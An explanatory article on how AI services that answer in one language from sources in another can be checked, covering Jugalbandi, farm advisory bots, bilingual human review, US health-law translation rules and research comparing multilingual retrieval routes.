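# Oversight of AI answers drawn from sources the user cannot read

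## How an AI answer reaches someone who cannot read its source

Many AI services answer people in one language from documents in another. When someone asks in Hindi about a pension, or in Twi about depression, the service translates the question into English, searches English documents, drafts an English answer and translates it back. The person gets a fluent reply but cannot read the documents it came from. Governments, charities and technology companies build these services because the documents people need often exist in only one or two languages. In India, English is the language of government, but only 11% of the country's 1.4 billion people speak it, according to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*.

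A person asks a question and reads the answer in the user language, while the documents are in the source language. The system, called a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, searches and drafts in a pivot language, which is usually English and usually also the source language. Such pipelines matter most to speakers of low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training AI systems, because official pages in those languages tend to be scarce too.

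The middle of the pipeline is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents the system fetches for the question, as well as from its training. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) divides RAG into retrieval and inference. In retrieval, the system converts the question and the documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question (the top five in the paper's experiments). In inference, the model receives the question and those passages in one prompt and writes an answer. The paper compares tRAG, which translates the question into English and searches English documents, with alternatives such as searching many languages at once. *XRAG* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of task,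 requires the answer to be in the same language as the question, even though some or all of the documents are in another language.

Written as a formula, the whole pipeline is:

answer = T₂( M( T₁(q), R(T₁(q)) ) )

Here q is the user's question, T₁ translates it into English, R retrieves passages, M is the model that drafts the answer, and T₂ translates the draft into the user's language. Both R and M use T₁(q), so if T₁ mistranslates the question, the system retrieves the wrong passages and answers the wrong question, and the result can still look consistent.

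### Jugalbandi, step by step

In April 2023 people in Biwan, a farming village south of New Delhi, began trying Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp assistant for government welfare schemes. Its builders included OpenNyAI, a collaborative working on AI and access to justice, and AI4Bharat, a language-technology centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Within weeks it covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes. The builders' accounts describe the design but include no accuracy measurements.

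A villager sends a text or voice note to a WhatsApp number. *Making Government Multilingual* reports that a speech recognition model called IndicWav2Vec transcribes voice notes, and a translation model called IndicTrans puts the text into English. IndicTrans also translates the answer back, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud to people who asked by voice. AI4Bharat made all of these models, and the builders used them as part of Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme.

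According to OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi Chatbot*, the notes that accompany the code, the team scraped descriptions of schemes from the government portal myscheme.gov.in and searched them with OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Another OpenAI model, which the notes call Davinci3, wrote the replies. The conversation moved between three states: working out what the user needs, settling which scheme they mean, and discussing that scheme. After each message, Davinci3 chose both the reply and the next state, so a badly translated message could spoil one answer and also send the rest of the conversation to the wrong scheme.

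The chatbot probably uses retrieval, as described in the code notes and by Prathamesh Kalamkar, a data scientist at Thoughtworks, the consultancy that helped build the system. Microsoft instead writes that the chatbot "fine-tuned" its models on government data, which would mean training the facts into them. Retrieval is better for anyone who wants to check an answer, because it leaves a specific page to compare the answer with.

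Users liked Jugalbandi. Vandna, an 18-year-old student in Biwan, asked it in Hindi which scholarships were open to her, picked one from the list it gave her, and learned what documents she needed. She told Microsoft that a web search would have given her a long list of links, while Jugalbandi "gives me one answer at a time."

OpenNyAI has since marked that code as deprecated and now maintains a general chatbot platform that comes with Bhashini's speech models and can fall back on Microsoft's Azure. AI4Bharat's components have also changed, and EkStep's *The Open Infrastructure* lists a newer model for each language step. The route is still in use. In *Kissan-Dost*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a WhatsApp adviser for farmers in Pakistan that translates every non-English question into English and gives the reply in the farmer's language. They chose English because earlier work suggests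 that multilingual models often reason more reliably in it.

### One question, from Pashto to English and back

The example below, including the agency page and the system's outputs, is invented. A Pashto speaker in an English-speaking country has lost a job and asks a benefits assistant for help. The Pashto terms for unemployment insurance, benefits, application and "may" (ښایي) follow Iowa Workforce Development's *د بٻکارۍ بیمې دعویدار لارښود*, a real handbook for people claiming unemployment insurance there.

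| Step | Language | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Official page | English | You may qualify if you apply within 30 days of losing your job. |
| Question, after speech recognition | Pashto | ما خپله دنده له لاسه ورکړې ده. ایا زه د بېکارۍ بیمې ګټې ترلاسه کولای شم؟ |
| Translated question | English | I have lost my job. Can I get unemployment insurance benefits? |
| Retrieved passage | English | You may qualify if you apply within 30 days of losing your job. |
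| Draft answer | English | You may qualify for unemployment insurance benefits if you apply within 30 days of losing your job. |
| Translated answer, then read aloud | Pashto | که تاسو د دندې له لاسه ورکولو وروسته په ۳۰ ورځو کې دننه غوښتنلیک وړاندې کړئ، ښایي د بېکارۍ بیمې د ګټو وړ شئ. |

In this run everything goes well. The Pashto answer keeps the deadline and keeps ښایي. Now suppose the last translation had come out like this instead:

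که تاسو د دندې له لاسه ورکولو وروسته په ۳۰ ورځو کې دننه غوښتنلیک وړاندې کړئ، د بېکارۍ بیمې د ګټو وړ یاست.

This is equally good Pashto, and it means "If you apply within 30 days of losing your job, you are eligible for unemployment insurance benefits." The translation leaves out "may", which is a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how certain a statement is. This omission causes a certainty shift, a change in how certain a statement sounds after someone translates or rewords it. If the translation had changed 30 days to 90, that would be a critical error, one that could lead the reader to do something harmful or costly, in this case miss the deadline.

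An English speaker could catch either mistake with back-translation, which means translating the Pashto answer back into English and comparing it with the original. The comparison then depends on another translation, which can have its own errors.

The example also shows why faithfulness needs a careful definition. Research on RAG usually defines it narrowly. Ali and colleagues, for instance, score whether an answer rests on the retrieved documents, and they measure translation quality separately. They also use four LLM judges, language models that grade another system's output, to grade the replies for correctness. On the narrow measure, the English draft above is fully faithful, whichever Pashto sentence follows it. The user needs a broader definition, in which faithfulness is the degree to which the answer they read matches the source, including how certain it sounds.

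Sometimes the system does not answer the question. In a refusal, it declines because of a rule or its safety training, for example when the operator has barred it from giving legal advice. In an abstention, it says that it does not know or that its documents do not cover the question. If the Pashto speaker asked whether resigning counts as losing a job, the system should abstain, because the page above does not settle it. Kalamkar explains that Jugalbandi's builders used prompts instructing the model to say politely that it did not know when a question was outside its subject. Refusals and abstentions also pass through the translator.

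### Who can read which text

Four parties have some connection to the Pashto answer, and they can read very different parts of the chain.

| Party | Official English page | English question and draft | Pashto question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Cannot read it | Never sees them | Reads them |
| Operator of the service | Reads it | Reads them, if it keeps logs | Has them, but cannot read them without Pashto-speaking staff |
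| Bilingual reviewer | Reads it | Reads them, if the operator shares them | Reads them |
| Author of the official page | Wrote it | Could read them, but normally never sees them | Normally never sees them, and probably could not read them |

Only the reviewer can check whether the Pashto answer matches the English page. This check, done by a person who reads both the source language and the user language, is called bilingual review. The pipeline does not include it, so an operator has to add it and pay for it. The author knows best why the page has "may" in it and what the exceptions are, but has no part in the exchange.

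*Large Language Models Humanize Technology* (2023) describes a variant in which a farmer asks in Punjabi about a scheme, and the model has an English document and an instruction to respond in the user's language. Removing the separate translation step may well prevent some errors, but it also removes the English draft, which was the only version of the answer that an English-speaking operator could have read.

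Jugalbandi's builders have described checks on both its sources and its answers. Gupta and Banerjee write in *AI, Justice, and the Ecosystem Approach* that users query "verified knowledge bases curated by subject matter experts." This curation checks what goes into the system, but not the translated answer it produces several steps later. Pratyush Kumar of AI4Bharat told Microsoft that people need to check the output by trying different inputs and flagging errors. But people can only flag the errors they notice. A villager can report a reply about the wrong scheme or one in garbled Hindi, but can't tell from the reply alone that a deadline given in good Hindi is wrong.

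Vinod Sankaranarayanan, Kalamkar's colleague at Thoughtworks, argued that the stakes for welfare schemes are modest because people who get a wrong answer will check it, discover the error, and come back, having wasted perhaps a few hours. He contrasted this with a proposed assistant for women facing harassment, where a wrong answer could be a matter of life and death. The contrast is fair, but he seems to underestimate the stakes for schemes because he assumes that people discover the error in time. Someone who hears "90 days" and goes to the office on day 60, after the real deadline, has lost the benefit and might never learn that the assistant was the reason.

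### Why a link to the English page is not a check

The obvious remedy is to cite the source, which helps English speakers. They also take much of an AI answer on trust, but they can open the page, find the sentence and see the word "may".

Most people who read an AI answer don't click through to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. The figure is much higher when people report their own habits. In the Digital News Report 2026, cited by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026) warns that people may misremember what they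 do or give the answer that sounds better. The browsing records are the safer guide, though they cover search summaries and not chatbots.

The English reader and the Pashto reader may behave in much the same way on an ordinary day, but they differ in what they can do when an answer matters. An English reader with a benefit at stake can check the deadline in a minute. If even one reader in a hundred opens the page, someone will eventually notice a mistake in a popular answer and complain, which protects the readers who didn't check. When a Pashto answer links to an English page, its readers can't easily make that check, and the people most likely to read the answer are the least likely to catch the mistake.

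A citation can also be wrong. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether the passages a system retrieved supported its answers in five languages. Even among answers that exactly matched the reference answer, between 7% (Telugu) and 47% (Japanese) had no support in any retrieved passage. The system is old, so these figures should not be taken as current. But a reader discovers this kind of failure by reading the source, and Muller and colleagues note that an English source next to an answer in the user's language suits "polyglot users," people who also understand English.

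The user could run the English page through a browser's translator, which is better than nothing. When Muller and colleagues had passages machine-translated for raters, they looked for cases where translation errors had caused raters to disagree about whether a passage supported an answer, and found none. But their languages were Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, and the answers were short facts, not conditions containing the word "may". The user would also be checking one machine translation against another, and could not tell which was right if they differed. myScheme, the portal that supplied Jugalbandi's text, offers automated translation from English into Indian languages and warns that it "may not be precise."

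The big consumer products often link to sources the user cannot read. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in seven languages and recorded every citation. For questions in Twi, a language of Ghana, 37.6% of citations led to pages that the researchers could identify as suited to the language, compared with 46.2% for Spanish. They judged this from web addresses, so they probably missed some pages in the right language. ChatGPT gave no sources in a third of its Twi responses.

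Jugalbandi's builders met some users who insisted on being able to check its answers. Kalamkar recalls that when Indian courts wanted a version, judges asked to trace each answer back to the original document, so the team built one that kept the original wording and paraphrased little. He thought ordinary citizens wanted the paraphrase. India's higher courts work in English, so their judges can read the linked source.

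## Four views on who should check the answer

Unlike judges in India's higher courts, most people who use these services can't check a chatbot's answer against its English source. Builders, researchers and translators disagree about who should check it. Some think experts should check the English draft, because the good documents are in English. Some would rather skip translation and search documents in the user's own language. Translators' groups want a bilingual person to review anything that affects someone's rights or health. Some researchers want to give users enough evidence to judge for themselves. A service can combine these approaches, but spending on one leaves less for the others.

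### Draft and check in one language

Teams that build advice services for farmers mostly work in English and translate the inputs and outputs. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation paid for the programme, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, ran it.

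One of their examples is a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. Once her question is translated into English, the system works out that it is about beans and that the answer depends on the weather. It then fetches a forecast and gives a language model both the forecast and planting advice from a library of agricultural documents. She hears the answer in Swahili five to eight seconds after asking.

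The main reason for working in English is that most good, current agricultural information exists only in English. Most of the teams gathered dozens of sources, some more than a hundred, and qualified staff had to read them to keep out advice that was wrong, outdated or irrelevant. This work was slow and never quite finished, but a team with an English library has to do it in only one language. An agronomist who reads English can also check a few hundred draft answers, and any fix to the library helps both Swahili and Hindi speakers. A service that drafted separately in ten languages would need people who could judge farming advice in all ten.

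The team behind AI Answers, a question-answering service for the Canadian government's website, Canada.ca, also favours drafting and checking in one language. The government publishes its pages in both English and French, so the team presumably wants this mainly to give experts a single set of answers to grade, and less because of missing documents.

However, an expert who approves the English draft hasn't checked what the farmer asked or what she heard. Collis and colleagues report that some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum," which the software wrote down as "machchharon" and the translator turned into "mosquitoes." The system then ran the wrong search and gave an irrelevant reply. An agronomist reading only the English would see a reasonable question about mosquitoes. Translation models from Google and Bhashini, which are among the best available for Hindi, translated some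 spellings of the word for paddy rice as "money."

The builders would keep the core of the system in English and improve how it handles other languages. They recommend putting native speakers on the team and want public investment in speech and translation models for languages that companies have little commercial reason to serve. They had particular trouble with Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, because software works poorly with languages that lack a standard script or much digital text. Better models would produce fewer bad translations, but the English-speaking expert still couldn't find the ones that remained.

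### Leave out the translation steps

A service can avoid translation in two ways. It can use a multilingual model that reads an English page and answers directly in Swahili, but the farmer still can't read the source. Or it can search documents that are already in Swahili. Only this approach lets the farmer open the source and check the answer as an English speaker would.

Viamo, which runs a telephone information service, and its engineering partner Sahaj built a multilingual retrieval system in Collis and colleagues' programme so that they could use farming advice in Swahili. In their research, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch argue that translating the question and searching only English documents misses information that was never published in English. They favour searching in many languages and then translating the passages found into a common language, such as English, before the model writes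 the answer.

Speed is another reason to use fewer steps. The farm services need at least four models to answer a spoken question, one each for speech recognition, translation, drafting and speech output, and callers notice the wait. Collis and colleagues report that the best language models can already combine translation and drafting for some languages, including Swahili and Hindi. So some builders who now defend an English core may drop the separate translator for practical reasons.

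Critics of this approach first point to the shortage of documents. A multilingual search can't find a Gikuyu guide to bean diseases if nobody has written one. Searching many languages at once helps, because the system can use a local guide if one exists and an English guide otherwise, but when it uses the English guide, the farmer again has a source she can't read.

The other drawback is that the operator loses the English draft and so needs Swahili-speaking staff even for routine checks. The draft gave the operator false comfort about the last translation step, because no user ever read it, but it is still useful for catching a wrong search or an outdated rule. An operator who gives it up should have another way to catch those errors.

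### Have a bilingual person review what matters

In Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, Meg Sears and Roya Pakzad describe what they see when nobody reviews machine translation. Sears co-founded the organisation, whose translators and interpreters work with asylum seekers and other people in crisis, and Pakzad directs the research group Taraaz. An asylum application can contain hundreds of documents. Applicants who can't get a translator run them through an AI tool, and officials then deny claims because of "inconsistencies" that the tool created. Respond Crisis Translation appeals such denials and files expert declarations about language to reverse deportation orders. Sears and Pakzad don't say how often translation errors lead to denials.

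They conclude that trained human linguists should review AI translations wherever the stakes are high, and that reviewers need to know the users' circumstances as well as the two languages. In their tests with Taraaz, one Farsi answer about a political refugee recommended contacting the Iranian embassy. A reviewer who only compared the translation with its draft could approve that sentence as accurate, but someone who has worked with refugees would see that it could put the refugee in danger.

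In Canada, the dispute is about jobs at the federal Translation Bureau, which serves government departments. The bureau plans to reduce its staff by 339 over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign. Morrison (2026), in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, reports that a federal union has accused the government of hypocrisy for making these cuts while defending French-language standards in trade talks with the United States. The union has an interest in keeping the positions, but its argument is relevant here because a department that wanted someone to compare an English page with a French answer would turn to the bureau's translators.

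Opponents of bilingual review argue that it costs too much and takes too long. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. For some languages, a service might struggle to find even one qualified reviewer.

Supporters reply that reviewing a machine's work is much quicker than translating from scratch. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviews research on hospitals and patients, including one study in which machine translation edited by a person was at least as good as professional translation and substantially faster. The review also shows that some languages need more editing than others. When researchers compared AI and professional translations of hospital discharge instructions in Spanish,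 Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the AI did about as well as the professionals only in Spanish.

A hospital can hold a discharge sheet for an hour while someone checks it, but a person using a chatbot expects an answer in seconds. So a chatbot operator can have people review only some answers, and has to decide which.

### What US law requires

In American health care, regulators have already made that choice. The rule is part of the regulations under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current version in May 2024. The official wording, at 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. An organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified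 human translator review the result if any of these is true:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The duty applies to health programmes that receive federal money, to HHS itself, and to the insurance exchanges set up under the Act. It also covers all the operations of a state's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. If a Medicaid office's assistant told a Pashto speaker how many days they had to appeal a decision, the answer would almost certainly need review. A question about unemployment insurance would normally fall outside the rule, because that isn't a health programme.

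eCFR's *Definitions* sets out who counts as a qualified translator. The person must have shown that they can write and understand both languages. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially in both directions, using any specialised vocabulary, "without changes, omissions, or additions" and with the tone of the original intact. They must also follow translators' professional ethics, including confidentiality. A missing "may" is an omission, so a reviewer who let it pass would fall short of this standard.

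HHS doesn't name a certificate that proves someone is qualified. But according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the department told health organisations that they can't rely on an employee who merely describes themselves as proficient. An LLM judge wouldn't satisfy the rule either, however accurate, because the reviewer has to be human.

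HHS seems to have written the rule with documents in mind, and it fits chatbots awkwardly. The law firm reports that critical documents must be reviewed "as soon as practicable." If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose in the evening, a translator who reads the log the next morning may be too late. A cautious operator could have translators approve a fixed set of answers in advance, or pass questions about doses and deadlines to bilingual staff.

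The review duty may also have a loophole. HHS defines machine translation as automated, text-based software that provides instant translations between languages without a qualified human's help. The last step of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline clearly fits this definition, but a multilingual model that reads an English page and writes directly in Pashto may not. If it doesn't, an operator could avoid the specific duty of review by switching to such a model, though it would still have a general duty to provide accurate and timely language help.

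HHS justified the duty with research that is now rather old. When it proposed the rule in 2022, it wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, especially into Spanish, but the results for Somali suggest that the reasoning still holds for many of the people the rule protects.

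The review duty has survived two legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi cancelled the 2024 regulations only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. Then in July 2026 HHS changed how it applies Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, not against policies that merely have unequal effects. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the change is limited to Title VI. The review duty comes from the separate section 1557 regulations and was still in the official text on 20 July 2026, so it appears to remain binding in late 2026.

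Federal policy outside health care has moved in the other direction. On 1 March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States. His order, *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked a policy from 2000 that told agencies to improve access for people with limited English. It didn't require agencies to change any services, and it left decisions about translated material to the head of each agency.

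The guidance that followed, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (14 July 2025), went further. In this memo, the Attorney General encouraged federal agencies to consider running some programmes only in English where the law allows. For people with limited English, the memo recommends "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. It doesn't require anyone to review the output, which departs from earlier government advice. A federal guide to translation technology, quoted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, states, "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator."

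The memo does ask for accuracy when a translated service is critical to an agency's mission. It also asks agencies to add a note saying the English version is authoritative. This note may do more harm than good for someone who can't read English. If a translated answer gets a deadline wrong, the agency can point to the English page, which the person couldn't read.

The Attorney General promised new guidance within 180 days, by 10 January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page, updated three days after the memo, says the department has suspended its language-access website and will replace the material there when it issues the new guidance. Departments have also been withdrawing their older guidance for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 version in April 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy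 Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Homeland Security withdrew its own in July 2026, as AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) shows.

None of this cancels the health rule. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and leave the duties of state and local health departments unchanged. HHS received the memo as a federal agency, but it is also bound by the review rule. Since the memo tells agencies to comply with existing law, the rule should take precedence. A Medicaid applicant can therefore insist on a human check, but the rule doesn't give that right to someone asking another federal agency about a tax refund or a pension.

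### Show users what to compare

Even where the law requires review, most everyday answers will reach people without it. Researchers who study how people use machine translation therefore want to help users notice problems themselves. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes an English speaker who has health guidance in English and a Spanish translation of it, and must decide whether the translation is safe to give to a neighbour.

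Software can help with that decision by giving a verdict, for example by highlighting suspected errors or writing a short assessment. It can also give the person something to compare, such as a back-translation or a question table. To make the table, a language model writes questions about the original text and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. The person looks for answers that don't match.

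Here is how a question table might look for the two faulty Pashto answers about unemployment insurance, one with the wrong deadline and one missing the word "may." The entries are invented.

| Question | Answer from the English page | Answer from the Pashto, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| How soon must you apply? | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
| Is someone who applies in time certain to qualify? | No, they may qualify | Yes, they are eligible |

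Ki and colleagues favour comparisons over verdicts because they want people to reason about the translation themselves instead of following a machine's instructions. In their experiment, the question tables improved people's decisions more than either kind of verdict. They don't expect users to replace translators. Participants who doubted a translation could mark it as needing "bilingual review before sharing," so their judgement determined which translations went to someone who could read both languages.

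But their participants could read the source. The Pashto speaker would need the table in Pashto, so software would have to translate the answers from the English page. If it repeated the original answer's mistake, both columns would show 90 days and the table would wrongly reassure the user. The table also depends on the model generating the right questions, and would miss the lost "may" without one about certainty.

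Comparison takes effort as well, and it can mislead. Ki and colleagues cite earlier work in which back-translation made people more confident in a translation without making their decisions more accurate. Someone who has just lost a job may have little patience for checking a table, and it seems unfair to leave the checking to the person who knows least about the rules. Ki and colleagues' best answer is that their participants found the question tables the least tiring of the aids they tested. Nobody checks most chatbot answers today, so even an imperfect table could prevent some mistakes, as long as it doesn't give false confidence too often.

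### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about money and who should bear the risk of an error. Much of the rest depends on four questions that researchers can test.

1. **Which route keeps more of the facts?** Builders with an English core are betting that better documents and better drafting make up for errors in two translations. Researchers on multilingual retrieval are betting that a direct route loses fewer deadlines, amounts and conditions. The answer may differ between Spanish and Pashto.
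2. **Do doubt and refusals survive translation?** Checking an English draft protects the user only if "may," "I don't know" and "I can't advise on that" reach them with the same force. If translation regularly makes answers sound more certain, experts could approve every draft and users would still be misled.
3. **Can users judge an answer without reading its source?** If they can, services could give them comparisons and save bilingual staff for the doubtful cases. If the aids mostly make people feel safer, then someone else has to do the checking.
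4. **Can machines replace bilingual readers?** An LLM judge that found critical errors in Pashto as reliably as a Pashto-speaking reviewer would remove most of the cost objection to checking every answer. Respond Crisis Translation doubts that this is close, partly because the judge in its tests never once marked itself "unsure."

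## Whether translating into English gives better answers

Some developers build systems that work mainly in English and expect good English documents to make up for errors in translation. In tests, models tend to answer better when they read their evidence in English. But systems that search only English documents do worse than systems that search in many languages and then translate what they find.

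### Where each route translates

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2026) compares four ways for a system to find and use sources when, for example, a Korean speaker asks who made the song "Barbie Girl." MonoRAG searches only Korean documents. tRAG translates the question into English and searches English documents. MultiRAG keeps the question in Korean and searches documents in every available language. CrossRAG runs the same search as MultiRAG, then translates the retrieved passages into English before the model reads them.

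| Route | Documents searched | Translated into English | Passages the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoRAG | User's language only | Nothing | R_user(q) |
| tRAG | English only | The question | R_English(T(q)) |
| MultiRAG | All available languages | Nothing | R_all(q) |
| CrossRAG | All available languages | The passages found | T(R_all(q)) |

The symbols are those of the earlier pipeline formula, with T for translation into English and the documents searched named after R.

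In this comparison the model had to write its answer directly in the user's language, so tRAG leaves out the last two steps of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, which are drafting the answer in English and translating it back.

Ranaldi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-8b and Command-R on about 20,000 factual questions from three public collections, MKQA, MLQA and XOR-TyDi QA. They gave the models passages retrieved from Wikipedia and used Google Translate for the translations. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores, where a score is the percentage of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the reference answer is "Aqua," those sequences are "Aqu" and "qua."

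| Route | MKQA | MLQA | XOR-TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 38.3 | 41.2 | 29.8 |
| monoRAG | 49.5 | 50.4 | 39.7 |
| tRAG | 50.2 | 50.4 | 38.6 |
| MultiRAG | 55.7 | 55.9 | 42.1 |
| CrossRAG | 58.0 | 58.6 | 44.7 |

CrossRAG also had the highest average on all three collections with the other two models. The weak result for tRAG is more surprising. GPT-4o did about as well with passages in the user's own language as with tRAG, even though English Wikipedia supplied 41 million passages, compared with 124,000 for Telugu, and all three collections were derived from English resources.

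Part of CrossRAG's lead over MultiRAG could come from the scoring, which penalises correct answers in the wrong language. To check, Ranaldi and colleagues translated all the answers into English and rescored them. CrossRAG stayed ahead with Llama and Command-R. MultiRAG is ahead with GPT-4o in the new table, but GPT-4o's CrossRAG figures are identical to those from before the translation, which looks like a copying error.

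### What an English-only search misses

Some of tRAG's failures come from mistranslating the question. One Spanish question asked who wrote the variations on "Campanita del lugar," a Spanish version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star." The answer was Mozart, but Google Translate turned the question into "Who wrote variations of Tinkerbell of the Place?" and the system fetched passages about Peter Pan and "Jingle Bells."

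But mistranslated questions seem to explain only a little of the gap. When Ranaldi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the translator, tRAG's accuracy rose by less than two points and was still 7 to 18 points below CrossRAG's with the same translator. Most of the loss probably occurs because the search never looks at documents in other languages. A stronger model won't fix that, because it can't use passages the system never fetched.

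If a service's library is entirely in English, tRAG loses no coverage, and the quality of the translated question matters more. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches German and French claims from social media to English scientific papers. Translating the claims with a large model, Llama 3 70B, gave better search results than using the original wording. A weaker translator, NLLB, improved the results for French but made them slightly worse for German.

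A service that uses a wide search could also show many users a source they can read, even if it gives the model an English translation of that source. Accuracy scores don't measure this advantage. Of the passages that Ranaldi and colleagues' system retrieved, 86% were in German for German questions in MKQA, and 46% were in Telugu for Telugu questions in XOR-TyDi QA.

### Why mixed evidence confuses models

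MultiRAG retrieves a better range of passages, but some models struggle to use them. For the Korean question about "Barbie Girl," it retrieved three passages from Korean Wikipedia and two from English Wikipedia. One of the English passages gave the correct answer, Aqua. Llama instead used a Korean passage about a Barbie film and answered that Mozart had composed the songs "in collaboration with contemporary pop producers." With CrossRAG, Llama answered Aqua. GPT-4o answered correctly from the mixed passages.

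The order of the passages also affected MultiRAG's scores, especially with Llama, but hardly affected CrossRAG's. Translating the passages helped most in low-resource languages, where CrossRAG scored 3.7 to 5 points higher than MultiRAG, depending on the model.

English seems to work well as the common language because models handle it best. Ranaldi and colleagues also tried translating passages into a language that resembles the user's. GPT-4o scored 33.4 on Thai questions with English passages and 30.2 with Chinese ones. It scored 65.5 on Russian questions with English passages and 51.8 with Finnish ones.

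This weakness may fade as models improve. Ranaldi and colleagues trained Llama on 18,000 translation examples and then gave it untranslated passages. Its MKQA score rose from 53.1 to 58.9, slightly above CrossRAG's 57.2, though CrossRAG kept a small lead on MKQA in low-resource languages.

### When the translator is weak

CrossRAG depends on a good translator, and many low-resource languages don't have one. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (Moon, Kim and Verma, 2025) proposes QTT-RAG, a method meant to help models cope with bad translations. It translates foreign passages into the user's language, the opposite direction to CrossRAG. A language model then compares each translation with the original and scores it from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency. The system attaches these scores to the passage and tells the answering model to trust passages originally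 written in the user's language first, then the translations with the highest scores.

In Korean, QTT-RAG beat the alternatives with all six models tested. With Exaone-3.5-7.8B, for example, it scored 40.0 on MKQA, compared with 33.4 for plain translation. Results in Finnish were more mixed, and one model did clearly worse with the scores than without them (55.4 against 60.1). In Chinese, QTT-RAG came first with only three of the six models, but it had less room to help because only 5% of the retrieved passages needed translating, compared with 23% in Korean.

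Moon and colleagues' plain-translation baseline, which they call CrossRAG, uses a small version of NLLB to translate passages into the user's language. Their results therefore don't show that QTT-RAG beats the version Ranaldi and colleagues tested, which translates passages into English.

An earlier method, DKM-RAG, rewrites translated passages to make them read better and fit the question. Moon and colleagues also checked 1,855 of these passages and found that in 11.5% of them the rewriting had added names, places or dates from the question that weren't in the original, which is a good reason not to let a model rewrite its evidence. One question asked when Gwisil Boksin, a seventh-century Korean general, had died. The system found a passage about the novelist Rumer Godden, who died on 8 November 1998, and the rewritten version gave that as the date of Boksin's death. A reviewer who saw only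 the rewritten passage would have thought the answer was well supported.

The quality scores could help with oversight, although Moon and colleagues didn't use them that way. An operator could send answers based on low-scoring translations to a bilingual reviewer. The operator would first need to check that the scores were reliable in the languages it serves, because the model giving them may be weak in those languages too.

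### When the search favours one language

Tests built on Wikipedia make search look easier than it is, because models have usually seen Wikipedia in training and can sometimes answer from memory when the search fails. In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from two United Arab Emirates government websites, one with 390 laws and the other with travel information. Both sites publish everything in English and Arabic.

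The researchers randomly kept either the English or the Arabic version of each document, so the full answer to a question existed in only one language. They used software to write about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, in a random mix of both languages. The system fetched 20 passages for each question, narrowed them to five, and passed those to the model Qwen-2.5-14B. An LLM judge compared the answers with reference answers. On a separate sample, native speakers agreed with the judge, or found the case debatable, at least 95% of the time.

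The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the laws with two embedding models, BGE-M3 and M-E5.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3 | M-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 67% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 68% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 30% | 22% |
| English | English | 68% | 70% |

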